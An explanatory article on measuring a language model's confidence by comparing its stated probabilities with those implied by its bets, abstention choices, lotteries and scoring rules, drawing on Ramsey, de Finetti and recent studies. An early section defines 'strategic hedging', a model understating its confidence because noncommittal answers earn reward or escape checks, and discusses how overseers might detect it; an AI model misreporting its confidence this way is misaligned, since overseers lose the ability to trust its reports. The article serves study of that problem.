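# Bets and other choices as evidence of a language model's confidence

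## Stated confidence, revealed confidence and hedging

The easiest way to find out how sure a language model is of an answer is to ask it. The reply may be a number ("about 70%") or a phrase ("quite likely"). Researchers also infer a model's confidence from its choices. They give it choices where the sensible option depends on how probable something is, such as a bet, a test that deducts points for wrong answers, or the option of passing the question to somebody else. Philosophers and economists have used people's choices in this way for about a century.

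A model's stated confidence can disagree with the confidence its choices imply. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. At 60%, ten such bets would gain twelve points and lose four on average, so anyone who cared only about the average result would accept. They would refuse only if they put the event's chance below one third.

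Several things could explain the refusal. The model may have reported 60% while its choices reflect a much lower probability, perhaps because 60% is the sort of figure people write in similar contexts. Or the report may be accurate and the model may avoid risk, turning down a bet that is favourable on average to escape a possible loss. It may also have misread the payoffs. If it took "two to one" to mean staking two points to win one, the bet would be worth taking only above two thirds, and 60% falls just short. Or the model may have no stable belief to report, so that a slightly different question would have drawn 40% or 75%, and it would have accepted a slightly different offer. Because a single refusal fits all of these explanations, experimenters have to vary the payoffs, the wording and the way they ask for the probability, and see which explanation still fits.

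### The terms

Stated confidence is the probability or confidence phrase a model gives when asked how likely something is. Revealed confidence is the probability, or range of probabilities, that would make the model's choice reasonable given the payoffs. It is often a range because a single choice only sets a limit on the probability. The refusal above, for example, is compatible with anything from zero to one third. Neither term assumes that a language model has beliefs in the way a person does.

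A model shows honest uncertainty when it states a weak confidence and chooses accordingly. If it says it is 60% confident, takes the two-to-one bet and declines a bet that risks nine points to win one (worth taking only above 90%), its choices are consistent with its stated confidence. If it says 60% but takes both bets, its choices suggest that it is hedging, which means stating a weaker confidence than the one that guides its choices. The model in the opening example does not hedge, because it states a stronger confidence than its choice suggests.

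A strategic hedge is a hedge that a model produces because noncommittal answers earn a reward or escape a check. The model need not have a plan. If the people or programs that grade it during training give higher marks to cautious answers, it can learn to be cautious without representing any aim of earning marks. Vague answers are also harder to catch in a contradiction. To show that a hedge is strategic, a researcher therefore needs evidence about incentives as well as a gap between the model's words and choices. The gap also has the same rival explanations as before, but in the opposite direction. A model that takes the nine-point risk may be risk-seeking or may have misread the offer.

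### Why an overseer would want more than the model's word

Someone who can check a model's answer has little need of the model's confidence in it. But when the answer is a forecast for next year, or a summary of more documents than anyone will read, the overseer must decide how far to rely on it, and the model's confidence is one of the few guides available. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models monitor and regulate their own processing, gives the clinical example of a system that refers a case to a clinician by replying "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing. This works only if the reply depends on the evidence in each case. If the system hedges on every case, the clinician has to review them all and learns nothing from the hedging about which ones are hard.

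Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility of asking models to report their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of doing complex analysis of their internal workings. This would be much more convenient, but it would work only if the reports were reliable. Training shapes how a model talks about its own certainty, and in ordinary conversation the model faces no penalty for stating a badly chosen number. A choice with payoffs gives a second measure of the model's confidence under different incentives, and an overseer can compare the two without knowing the right answer.

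A model's bets are not necessarily a better guide to its confidence than its statements. Points in a prompt are not money, and training may have shaped how a model responds to offers of bets as well as how it talks. Liu and colleagues adopt a distinction from psychology that divides metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring (such as judging one's uncertainty) and control (using that judgment to plan or redirect effort). Stated confidence is evidence about monitoring. Revealed confidence comes from control, so a fault in control can make the two differ even when monitoring is sound. Studies disagree about how well current models do either. The survey cites some that find behaviour resembling human metacognition and others that conclude that models are still far from giving effective judgments of confidence.

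### Three usual measures of confidence

Most research on the confidence of language models relies on verbal reports, token probabilities or agreement among repeated samples, not on bets.

A researcher can get a verbal report by asking the model how confident it is. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of small models that anyone can download, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked in a follow-up request after each answer, once for a decimal between 0 and 1 and once, in different words, for a percentage. The method can be used with any system that can hold a conversation, but it fails when the model does not supply a number. Under one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure in only 0.2% of cases on a sentiment classification test, though it did so much more often under other wordings.

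A language model produces text by assigning a probability, at every step, to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the token probability of the letter the model picks. Karmakar and Chatterjee had each model generate a single token and recorded the probabilities of up to 200 candidates. Some of the probability goes to tokens that are not answers, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. If the letter C receives 0.30 and all the valid letters together receive 0.40, the raw confidence in C is 0.30 and the confidence normalised over the valid letters is 0.75.

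That choice of definition can greatly change the measured calibration error. To calculate expected calibration error, the standard summary of miscalibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the difference in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving from raw to normalised probabilities changed the error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme combination, with the same model and answers, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

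Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among its samples, without access to its internals. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a researcher can ask the same question twenty times and count how often the same answer comes back. Fourteen matching answers out of twenty give a confidence of 70%. If the answers are free-form, a person or another model must first judge which ones mean the same thing. The method's weakness is that it can give high confidence to a wrong answer, since a model may repeat a misconception found throughout its training text all twenty times.

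These measures can differ widely for the same model. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the five models at the centre of the audit were right on 16% to 29% of questions. Their average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence on the same questions. Llama-3.2-3B had a calibration error of 0.085 by token probabilities and 0.625 by verbal report, so it was fairly well calibrated by the first measure and wildly overconfident by the second. On easier tests, the verbal error was mostly about the same as the token-probability error or smaller. The five models have roughly three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the size of these gaps should not be generalized to those systems. The warning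 against treating any one of these figures as "the" confidence of a model still applies to them.

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, so it shouldn't be taken as the model's real opinion and the verbal report as a distortion of it. When a model has written a page of reasoning in favour of C, the letter C becomes nearly certain as the next token, whether or not the reasoning was any good. A high token probability also doesn't show that the model would act on the answer if a mistake carried a large penalty, which is what bets and penalties are meant to test.

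### Calibration and coherence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of the answers in which it has 60% confidence are correct. A model is coherent if its reports and choices agree with one another, whether or not they are accurate. The table describes four imaginary models, each of which states 60% confidence on every question in a long series.

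| Stated confidence | Revealed confidence | Share correct | Is the stated confidence calibrated? | Are words and choices coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | No | No |

A model that states 60% confidence, acts on 60% and is right 90% of the time is underconfident, but it is not hedging, because it reports the same confidence that it acts on. Calibration scores alone would not distinguish it from a model that states 60%, acts on 90% and is right 90% of the time. An overseer has most reason to worry about this second model, because its choices reflect better information than its reports do. A model that states 60%, acts on 90% and is right only 60% of the time also meets the definition of a hedge, but its stated confidence is accurate and its choices are overconfident. Finding a hedge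 therefore does not settle which of the two figures an overseer should trust.

Unlike calibration, coherence can be measured without an answer key, so it is attractive where nobody can check the answers. Neither guarantees that the confidence is informative. Liu and colleagues separate calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and may be perfectly coherent, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to double-check.

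### Belief as a readiness to act

The idea of reading confidence from choices goes back to *Truth and Probability*, an essay that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the suggestion that it is the strength of a feeling, because people hardly feel anything about the things they take most for granted.

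In Frank Ramsey's best example of measuring confidence without a bet, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sets off along it, then sees someone half a mile away across the fields who could give directions. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the walk is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident the traveller already is. Suppose arriving at the right place is ten units better than arriving at the wrong one. If the longest detour the traveller would accept is as bad as losing two units, the traveller is 80% confident, because removing a one-in-five chance of losing ten units is worth two. A language model that may pay to consult an expert before answering is in much the same position.

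Ramsey thought the ordinary method of offering bets was fundamentally sound but imprecise. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, people may enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. He therefore proposed measuring values before beliefs. His method starts with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself. If the person is equally happy to receive the better of two prizes when the proposition is true and the worse when it is false, or the reverse, the proposition counts as believed to degree one half. The person's choices between gambles on it can be used to build a scale of value, and that scale can then be used to work out all their other degrees of belief from their choices.

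In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short 1929 postscript to his earlier essay, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability. He treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value the outcomes. This later view suits language models rather well, because a researcher can say which probability would make sense of a set of choices and leave open what, if anything, inside the system corresponds to it.

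Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently reached a similar position and published it first, from 1930 onwards. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would trade a ticket worth one unit if the event happens, when somebody else decides whether she buys or sells. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, she has a reason not to set the price too high or too low. De Finetti then asked which sets of prices are coherent, meaning that no combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss. A person who prices a ticket on rain at 0.6 and a ticket on no rain also at 0.6 can be made to pay 1.2 for a pair that will return 1. But one person can price rain at 0.1 and another at 0.9, and both can be coherent.

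In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against the stronger claim that a degree of belief simply is a disposition to bet. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. No bet could offer him anything that matters to him, so he has no betting prices, yet he may be more confident of some things than of others. If such a monk is possible, belief and betting are distinct. A defender can reply that bets still measure belief in those who do have preferences, as a thermometer measures temperature without being temperature. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes that bets can mismeasure belief. It also leaves a difficulty for language models, which may be closer to the monk than human bettors are, because it is unclear whether points announced in a prompt matter to a model in any way that resembles wanting.

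A narrower objection applies even when the stakes matter. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's confidence in a proposition can differ from her confidence that it would be true if she bet on it. Someone who is almost sure that she will not gamble today should refuse a bet on that proposition at any price, because accepting would make it false. Her refusal is therefore no evidence of how sure she was. A related problem, the one Ramsey had noticed, arises when researchers offer a model a bet on its own answer. The offer may lead the model to work through the problem again. The bet then reflects its confidence after the second attempt, while the stated figure reflects its confidence before, so the two can differ even if the model did not hedge.

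## How a choice is converted into a probability

Suppose a model can bet on its own answer or decline and get nothing. If it bets, it wins W points if the answer is right and loses L points if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the bet earns pW − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + W). That fraction is the decision threshold, the probability at which the two options have equal expected value. For the earlier bet that gains two points or loses one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third.

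### One threshold in several forms

Researchers write the threshold differently for different tasks, but it is the same fraction each time.

| Decision | Payoffs | Worth doing when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Take a bet | Win r or lose 1 | 1/(r + 1) |
| Answer a question | +1 if right, −λ if wrong, 0 for abstaining | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Answer a question, rescaled | +(1 − τ) if right, −τ if wrong, 0 for abstaining | τ |
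| Act on a suspicion | A false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN | c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN) |

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a penalty, λ, for wrong answers. With no penalty, a model should always answer, since a wrong guess loses nothing. With λ = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 4, only if it is more than 80% confident.

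*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the payoffs from the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so answering has an expected score of p − 0.85. Dividing the payoffs in the penalty version by 1 + λ gives the same amounts, so a model that maximized its expected score would make the same choices under either scheme.

The last row covers decisions such as whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × c_FP from treating, because the patient may be healthy, and p × c_FN from not treating. If needless treatment is four times as bad as a missed case, treatment is worthwhile only when p is above 80%.

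An experimenter can present the same threshold as many different decisions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds every version of a decision from a single threshold and a base amount of 100. For a threshold of 80%, the model may have to decide whether to stake 100 to win 25, whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays out 125, or whether to spend 100 on an intervention that averts a loss of 125. Other versions replace the amounts with a statement that one error is four times as bad as the other. The researchers round the amounts for readability, then recompute the threshold from the rounded figures in every prompt to make sure it has not changed.

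All these formulas assume that the model wants as many points as possible on average. Researchers can usually assume at least that people prefer more money to less. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that any specific assumption of this sort is hard to justify for a language model, and that credible incentives are hard to create in a simulated choice. Any estimate of revealed confidence therefore depends on the assumption that the model values the payoffs as the prompt describes them.

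### From a bound to an interval

A single choice shows only which side of the threshold p is on. To narrow the range, an experimenter offers a series of bets at different odds and looks for the point where the model switches from accepting to refusing. A model that will risk four points to win one (threshold 80%) but won't risk nine to win one (threshold 90%) has a revealed confidence between 80% and 90%. Bets with thresholds between 80% and 90% would narrow the range further.

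To detect a model that understates high confidence, the ladder has to include bets that risk more than they can win. Suppose a model states 60% confidence but acts as if it were 95% confident. It will accept an even bet, and any bet that wins more than it risks, but so would a model that really was 60% confident, because none of those bets has a threshold above 50%. Only a bet with a threshold between 60% and 95% can distinguish the two models, which means asking them to risk between 1.5 and 19 points to win one. An experiment that offers only even or better odds could run for thousands of questions without detecting the understatement.

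Choices near the threshold are weaker evidence than choices far from it. Under the penalty scheme, answering instead of abstaining changes the expected score by (1 + λ)(p − τ). At λ = 4, a model with a belief of 82% gives up a tenth of a point by abstaining, whereas one with a belief of 98% gives up nine tenths. A small lapse could explain the first refusal much more easily than the second. Because of the factor 1 + λ, the same misjudgment loses more points under a heavier penalty, so *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* divides by this factor when comparing the points that models lose through poor decisions.

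Adding rungs to the ladder may not reduce the interval to a single probability. The economics paper *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes Smith's 1961 proposal to define a subjective probability by the interval of odds at which someone agrees to bet. A person might pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that pays one unit if it rains, but sell the same ticket only for 0.75 or more. De Finetti's rule, under which somebody else decides who buys and who sells, would force this person to name a single price. Without that rule, the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 could reflect an imprecise belief or a reluctance to bet. Offering a model both sides of each bet can reveal such a gap, but doesn't show which of these explains it.

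The prompt should state the payoffs in full, as in "you lose 4 points if wrong and gain 1 if right", rather than as odds such as "four to one". *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers to questions about causation. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and Mistral did so for only 2%. Taken literally, odds of 1:1 mean a confidence of 50%, yet GPT-4o was right on 67% of the questions and, on a scale of 0 to 100, rated its confidence at 95 or more for 40% of them. The paper attributes the odds to a misunderstanding of the word "odds". These models are now old, but "four to one" is ambiguous for human readers too.

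### What the size of a bet adds

A researcher can offer one bet instead of many and let the model choose how much to stake. A stake can take any value, so this seems more efficient, but how much a bettor should stake depends on more than the probability.

Suppose a ticket costs q and pays one unit if the event happens. A bettor who spends a fraction f of their capital on tickets multiplies that capital by 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. If the bettor gives the event probability p, their expected gain, as a fraction of capital, is f(p − q)/q. A bettor with linear utility, who values each extra unit as much as the last, does best to stake everything when p is above q and nothing when p is below it, so the size of the stake shows only whether p is above or below q.

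A bettor with logarithmic utility values each doubling of capital equally, and so has good reason to avoid ruin. This bettor stakes the fraction f of capital that maximises p log(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). The solution is f = (p − q)/(1 − q), which gamblers call the Kelly criterion. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, f is one third, so a bettor with 300 points would spend 100 on 400 tickets and finish with either 600 points or 200.

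A researcher who knows that the utility is logarithmic can rearrange the formula as p = q + f(1 − q) and recover the 50% belief from the stake. If the utility is not logarithmic, the formula gives the wrong belief. A more cautious bettor, who values a capital of w at −1/w, would stake about 15% in the same position, and the formula would give a belief of about 37% instead of 50%. A bettor with linear utility would stake everything, and the formula would give 100%. The size of a bet is therefore a reliable measure of a single belief only if the assumed utility is right. Bet sizes can still be useful for comparing a model's confidence across questions, provided that its attitude to risk stays the same.

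### Matching probabilities

Attitudes to risk distort ordinary bets too. If a model counts each lost point double, it will accept a bet that risks L to win W only when its probability of winning is above 2L/(2L + W), so it will turn down some bets that its belief would justify. To avoid this, an experimenter can offer a choice between a bet that the model's answer is right and a lottery with the same prize and a known chance of winning, instead of a choice between a bet and nothing. The matching probability is the chance of winning at which the lottery is as attractive as the bet.

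This works because the bet and the lottery offer the same prize. Let u(X) be the value of the prize and u(0) the value of getting nothing. The bet is worth p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(0), and a lottery with winning chance m is worth m × u(X) + (1 − m) × u(0). The difference between them is (p − m) × (u(X) − u(0)). If the prize is better than nothing, this difference is positive exactly when p exceeds m. The curvature of the utility function doesn't affect which option is worth more, because both have the same two possible outcomes and differ only in the probability of the better one.

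Suppose a model says it is 55% confident in an answer, and is then offered a choice between a bet on that answer and a lottery for the same prize. It chooses the bet when the lottery's chance of winning is 60%, 70% or 80%, but chooses the lottery at 90%. Its revealed confidence is therefore between 80% and 90%. The choice at 60% is inconsistent with the stated figure, since a model that was 55% confident should have taken the lottery.

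Suppose the model is 85% confident, counts losses double, and is offered an ordinary bet that risks four points to win one. The bet would gain it 0.85 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25 points, on average. But doubling the loss raises the threshold for accepting from 4/5 to 8/9, about 89%, so the model refuses. Someone who knew only of the refusal would conclude that the model was less than 80% confident. If the researcher offered a series of ordinary bets with increasing amounts at risk, the model would risk two points to win one but not three, and its confidence would appear to be between 67% and 75%. If it counted losses five times over, its confidence would appear to be about 53%, barely above even odds.

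Experimenters learn more by using both methods on the same questions, because the lotteries give the model's belief and the ordinary bets then show how heavily it weighs losses. They can also estimate a model's attitude to risk directly, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) does from models' choices about accepting contracts.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses lottery matching to estimate the probability a model attaches to a phrase of uncertainty. It tells the model to choose, without reasoning, between two chances of winning $100, one given as a number and the other described only by the phrase. Varying the number shows which probability the model treats as equivalent to the phrase. Studies of hedging need a rough estimate of this probability to tell whether "fairly likely" is an understatement. However, the method measures how the model interprets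 a phrase in an offer and does not measure how sure the model is of anything itself.

A matching probability also measures the model's confidence accurately only if the model treats an "80% lottery" as having an 80% chance of winning. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) constructs a probability scale from choices alone, extending Ramsey's method for finding a proposition believed to degree one half. The experimenter looks for a lottery whose n tickets the person considers equally likely to win. For that person, the probability that one of the first k tickets wins is then k/n. A researcher could check whether a language model is indifferent between holding tickets 1 to 80 and holding tickets 21 to 100 in a 100-ticket lottery. A preference for either set would mean that something other than the chance of winning was affecting the choice.

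Some people are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer a known chance to one they have to judge for themselves. They would switch to even a fair lottery too early, so their matching probability would fall below their belief. When the bet is on a person's own performance, the bias can go the other way. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people's matching probabilities for their own performance were 18% higher than their true beliefs, because they liked having control over the outcome. When other non-monetary motives are also counted, the study concludes that at least 68% of apparent overconfidence is deliberate overreporting. Language models may not share the taste for control, but a bet on a model's own answer has the same structure. If the same 18% inflation applied to the model in the example, a matching probability of 85% would correspond to a belief of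 about 72%. The stated 55% would still be a hedge, but only about half as large.

### Outside stakes

Equal prizes remove the effect of curved utility only if the person has no other stake in whether the event happens. If they do have one, the lottery method can produce a figure that differs from their belief, unless their utility is linear in money. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler worked out this condition in an analysis that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reprinted in 1999 as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*.

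For example, a farmer with logarithmic utility will have 150 units of wealth if it rains and 50 if there is a drought, and she considers the two equally likely. An experimenter offers her a choice between a bet that pays 50 units if there is a drought and a lottery that pays 50 units with a stated probability. The prize would double her wealth in a drought but increase it by only a third after rain. Because the bet pays when she needs the money most, she prefers it to any lottery with a winning chance below about 71%. Her matching probability is therefore about 71%, although she believes the chance of drought is 50%.

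Training could conceivably give a language model something that works like an outside stake in being right. The model would then already be better off when its answer was correct, even without the prize. If extra reward mattered less to it at that point, its matching probability would be lower than its belief, so the test would understate its confidence and might miss a hedge. It is unknown whether any model has such a stake, but the possibility is a reason to include questions about forecasts and other people's claims as well as the model's own answers.

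### Asking for the number directly

A ladder of lotteries requires several choices per question. Economists have devised mechanisms in which the participant reports only one number and does best by reporting it honestly. One of these, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, was introduced in 1964 to measure utility, but it can also elicit a probability. The participant names a number m, and the experimenter then draws x at random between 0 and 1. If x is greater than m, the participant plays a lottery with winning chance x. Otherwise, the participant gets the bet on the event, for the same prize.

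Participants have the best chance of winning when they report what they believe. Suppose a participant believes the event is 85% likely but reports 55%. If x is 0.60, the procedure assigns a 60% lottery instead of a bet with an 85% chance. If the participant reports 95% and x is 0.90, they keep the 85% bet and miss a 90% lottery. For a belief p and a report m, the overall chance of winning is pm + (1 − m²)/2, which is highest when m equals p. Reporting 55% instead of 85% reduces it from about 86% to 82%.

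In 2009, Edi Karni described mechanisms of this type that reveal subjective probabilities without assuming that people are neutral towards risk, or even that they maximise expected utility. Hao and Houser (2011) compared two versions in the laboratory. In the "declarative" version, participants state a probability outright. In the "clock" version, the lottery's chance of winning rises and participants indicate when they would rather have the lottery. Both versions reward honesty equally in theory, but the clock elicited beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive about the incentives. Participants using the clock only have to compare two options at a time and don't need to understand why the procedure rewards honesty. A ladder of separate choices gives a language model the same advantage.

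Proper scoring rules are another way to elicit a probability. They base the payment on the reported probability and the outcome, so that a truthful report earns the most on average. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the best-known rule, which Brier introduced in 1950. Someone who reports a probability of s receives 1 − (1 − s)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − s² dollars if it doesn't. A report of 80% therefore earns $0.96 or $0.36. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to earn (p − s)² dollars less by reporting s than by reporting p.

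This proof assumes that the value of money is linear. A report of 50% earns $0.75 whatever happens, so someone who dislikes risk will want to move their report towards 50%. A person who values money at its square root and believes that an event is 80% likely does best to report about 74%. Kadane and Winkler show that ruling out outside stakes is enough to correct lotteries but not scoring rules, although the distortion in scoring rules disappears as the payments shrink towards zero.

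Hossain and Okui's solution, in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), was to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money. Under the usual version, a report of s gives a 1 − (1 − s)² chance of the prize if the event happens and a 1 − s² chance if it doesn't. Because the only outcomes are the prize or nothing, the curvature of a person's utility function doesn't affect which report is best, and anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should tell the truth. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) presents this as a general way to elicit honest opinions from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The average chance of winning under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure has the same form, except that a false report lowers it by (p − m)²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule.

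### How people respond to sound mechanisms

People don't always do what these proofs show to be best. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They showed the students a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one, such as eight in ten, and asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number. The experimenters told every participant that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

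Some participants also saw the exact chances of winning that went with each possible report. They gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who saw no figures. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Only the participants who saw the figures tended to err towards 50%. Another group received the figures as feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

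The payoffs help to explain this. If the urn has an 80% chance of being red, an honest report wins the prize 84% of the time overall. Reporting 70% lowers this by only one percentage point, but if the urn is blue, it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. Several participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Their measured attitudes to risk did not predict who would do this. When participants had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, their reports no longer shifted towards 50%, but false reports were still much more common than in the group without figures.

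Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose among the same pairs of winning chances, given a known 20% or 30% chance that the red ticket would count. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, and they erred towards the centre more often than towards the nearer extreme. This suggests that the incentives caused the errors, rather than confusion about what the question meant.

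The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants saw no figures, men put their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. When the figures were visible, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the centre bias by reanalysing data from the original experiments, without new participants. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular belief elicitations discourage truthful reporting. In the experiment reported in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared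 incentive mechanisms with simply asking people and found that the mechanisms' theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

The direction of the error matters most for research on hedging, because a participant who knows that the chance is 80% and reports 70% looks the same as someone who is hedging. The payment scheme was intended to prevent understatement, but here it encouraged it. A language model that reads a scoring rule in its prompt could make the same error, or could work through the arithmetic and avoid it. Researchers can adapt the urn test to find out, by giving the model a known probability, asking it to report that probability with and without the table of payoffs, and checking whether the table moves the answer towards 50%.

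Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with starker incentives. If a theory only requires knowing whether someone thinks an event is more than 30% likely, an experimenter can ask about that cutoff instead of the exact probability. A single bet or lottery choice is a question of this kind. It is less precise, but the respondent can't shift their answer to a slightly safer number.

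## Bets on forecasts and on the model's own answers

A researcher can compare a model's stated confidence with its choices by asking for the probability of an event and then offering a bet on it. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) did this with forecasting questions. A later version, titled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, adds a test in which models can use a search tool.

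They tested three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so all of them are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Later studies have found greater coherence in stronger models.

### Betting against a market price

The bets were on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts. All opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

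Pal and colleagues measured each model's belief in two ways. They asked the model for a probability between 0 and 1, which it could give after some analysis. They also asked it for a single letter, T or F, and took the normalised token probability of T. Then they described a betting market on the same question, with the Metaculus forecast as the price. For the revenue question, the price of Yes was 45.4%. They asked the model how much of $100 it would bet and on which side.

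Some prompts told the model to maximise linear utility and others logarithmic utility. At that price, a model that assigns Yes a 60% probability should bet the whole $100 on Yes under linear utility and about $27 under logarithmic utility.

As a control, the researchers offered similar bets on a fair coin. In the prompt shown in the paper, the market probability of heads is 25%, so a bettor with logarithmic utility should put a third of its capital on heads. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial settings like this.

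The models did much worse on the real questions. The researchers calculated the best bet for each measured belief and how far, in dollars, the actual bet was from it. They did the same for a bettor that never bets and for one that gives every event a 50% chance. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than those of either simple bettor.

A model could do badly on this measure just by choosing the wrong amounts, so the researchers also checked whether it had bet on the side its measured confidence favored. No combination of model, utility function and confidence measure produced a match on more than 79% of questions, and the GPT models bet against their measured beliefs more often than not. Still, a model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 85% to 90%, so something other than the probability measured beforehand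 was guiding the bets fairly consistently.

### Why a model may bet against its own forecast

A bettor should bet on Yes if its probability for the event is above the market price, and on No if it is below. If a model's forecast is 70% and the market price implies 80%, the model should bet on No, even though its forecast is that the event will probably happen. A model that always bet on the outcome it considered more likely would choose the wrong side here. If its forecasts were usually less extreme than the market's, it would choose the wrong side on most questions, which is one way to get a match rate below half.

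The coin control can't detect this mistake. Neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so a model that habitually bets on the likelier outcome can't do so here, and may correctly compare the price with 50%. A better control would be a draw from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red, with a market price of 80% for red. A model that understood the bet would bet against red.

Seeing the price may also change the model's belief. A model that gave the revenue question 60% learns from the bet that the market probability is 45%, and it has good reason to revise its forecast, particularly if it recognises a Metaculus question. The prompt encourages this by giving the price before telling the model to form its own estimate, and the model isn't required to keep the probability it gave earlier. Pal and colleagues warn the model, in the printed prompt, that the market is inefficient and may not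 reflect the true odds. But the first version of their paper describes the market as "fair and arbitrage-free", and a bettor who believed that would have reason to adopt the price as its own probability.

Revising its forecast towards the market price could explain why a model bets too little, but that alone can't explain a bet on the wrong side. Suppose the model averages its 60% with the market's 45.4%, giving the market three times as much weight. Its new belief is about 49%, and its best bet under logarithmic utility falls from $27 to $7. The $7 bet is $20 too small when scored against the original belief, but it is consistent with the new one. It is still a bet on Yes, because an average of the two numbers stays on the same side of the price as the original forecast, however much weight the market gets.

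But moving toward the price can make the model much more likely to bet against its earlier forecast. Once its belief is within four points of the price, a small variation in its new estimate is enough to move it to the other side of the price. A model that adopts the price entirely has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt requires it to bet, so its bet will match its earlier forecast only by chance.

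These models also seem to handle new information badly. In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's medical record, measured the probability they assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest of the record and measured it again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. A market price is a different kind of information, but a model that handles a blood glucose reading this badly might well overreact to a price.

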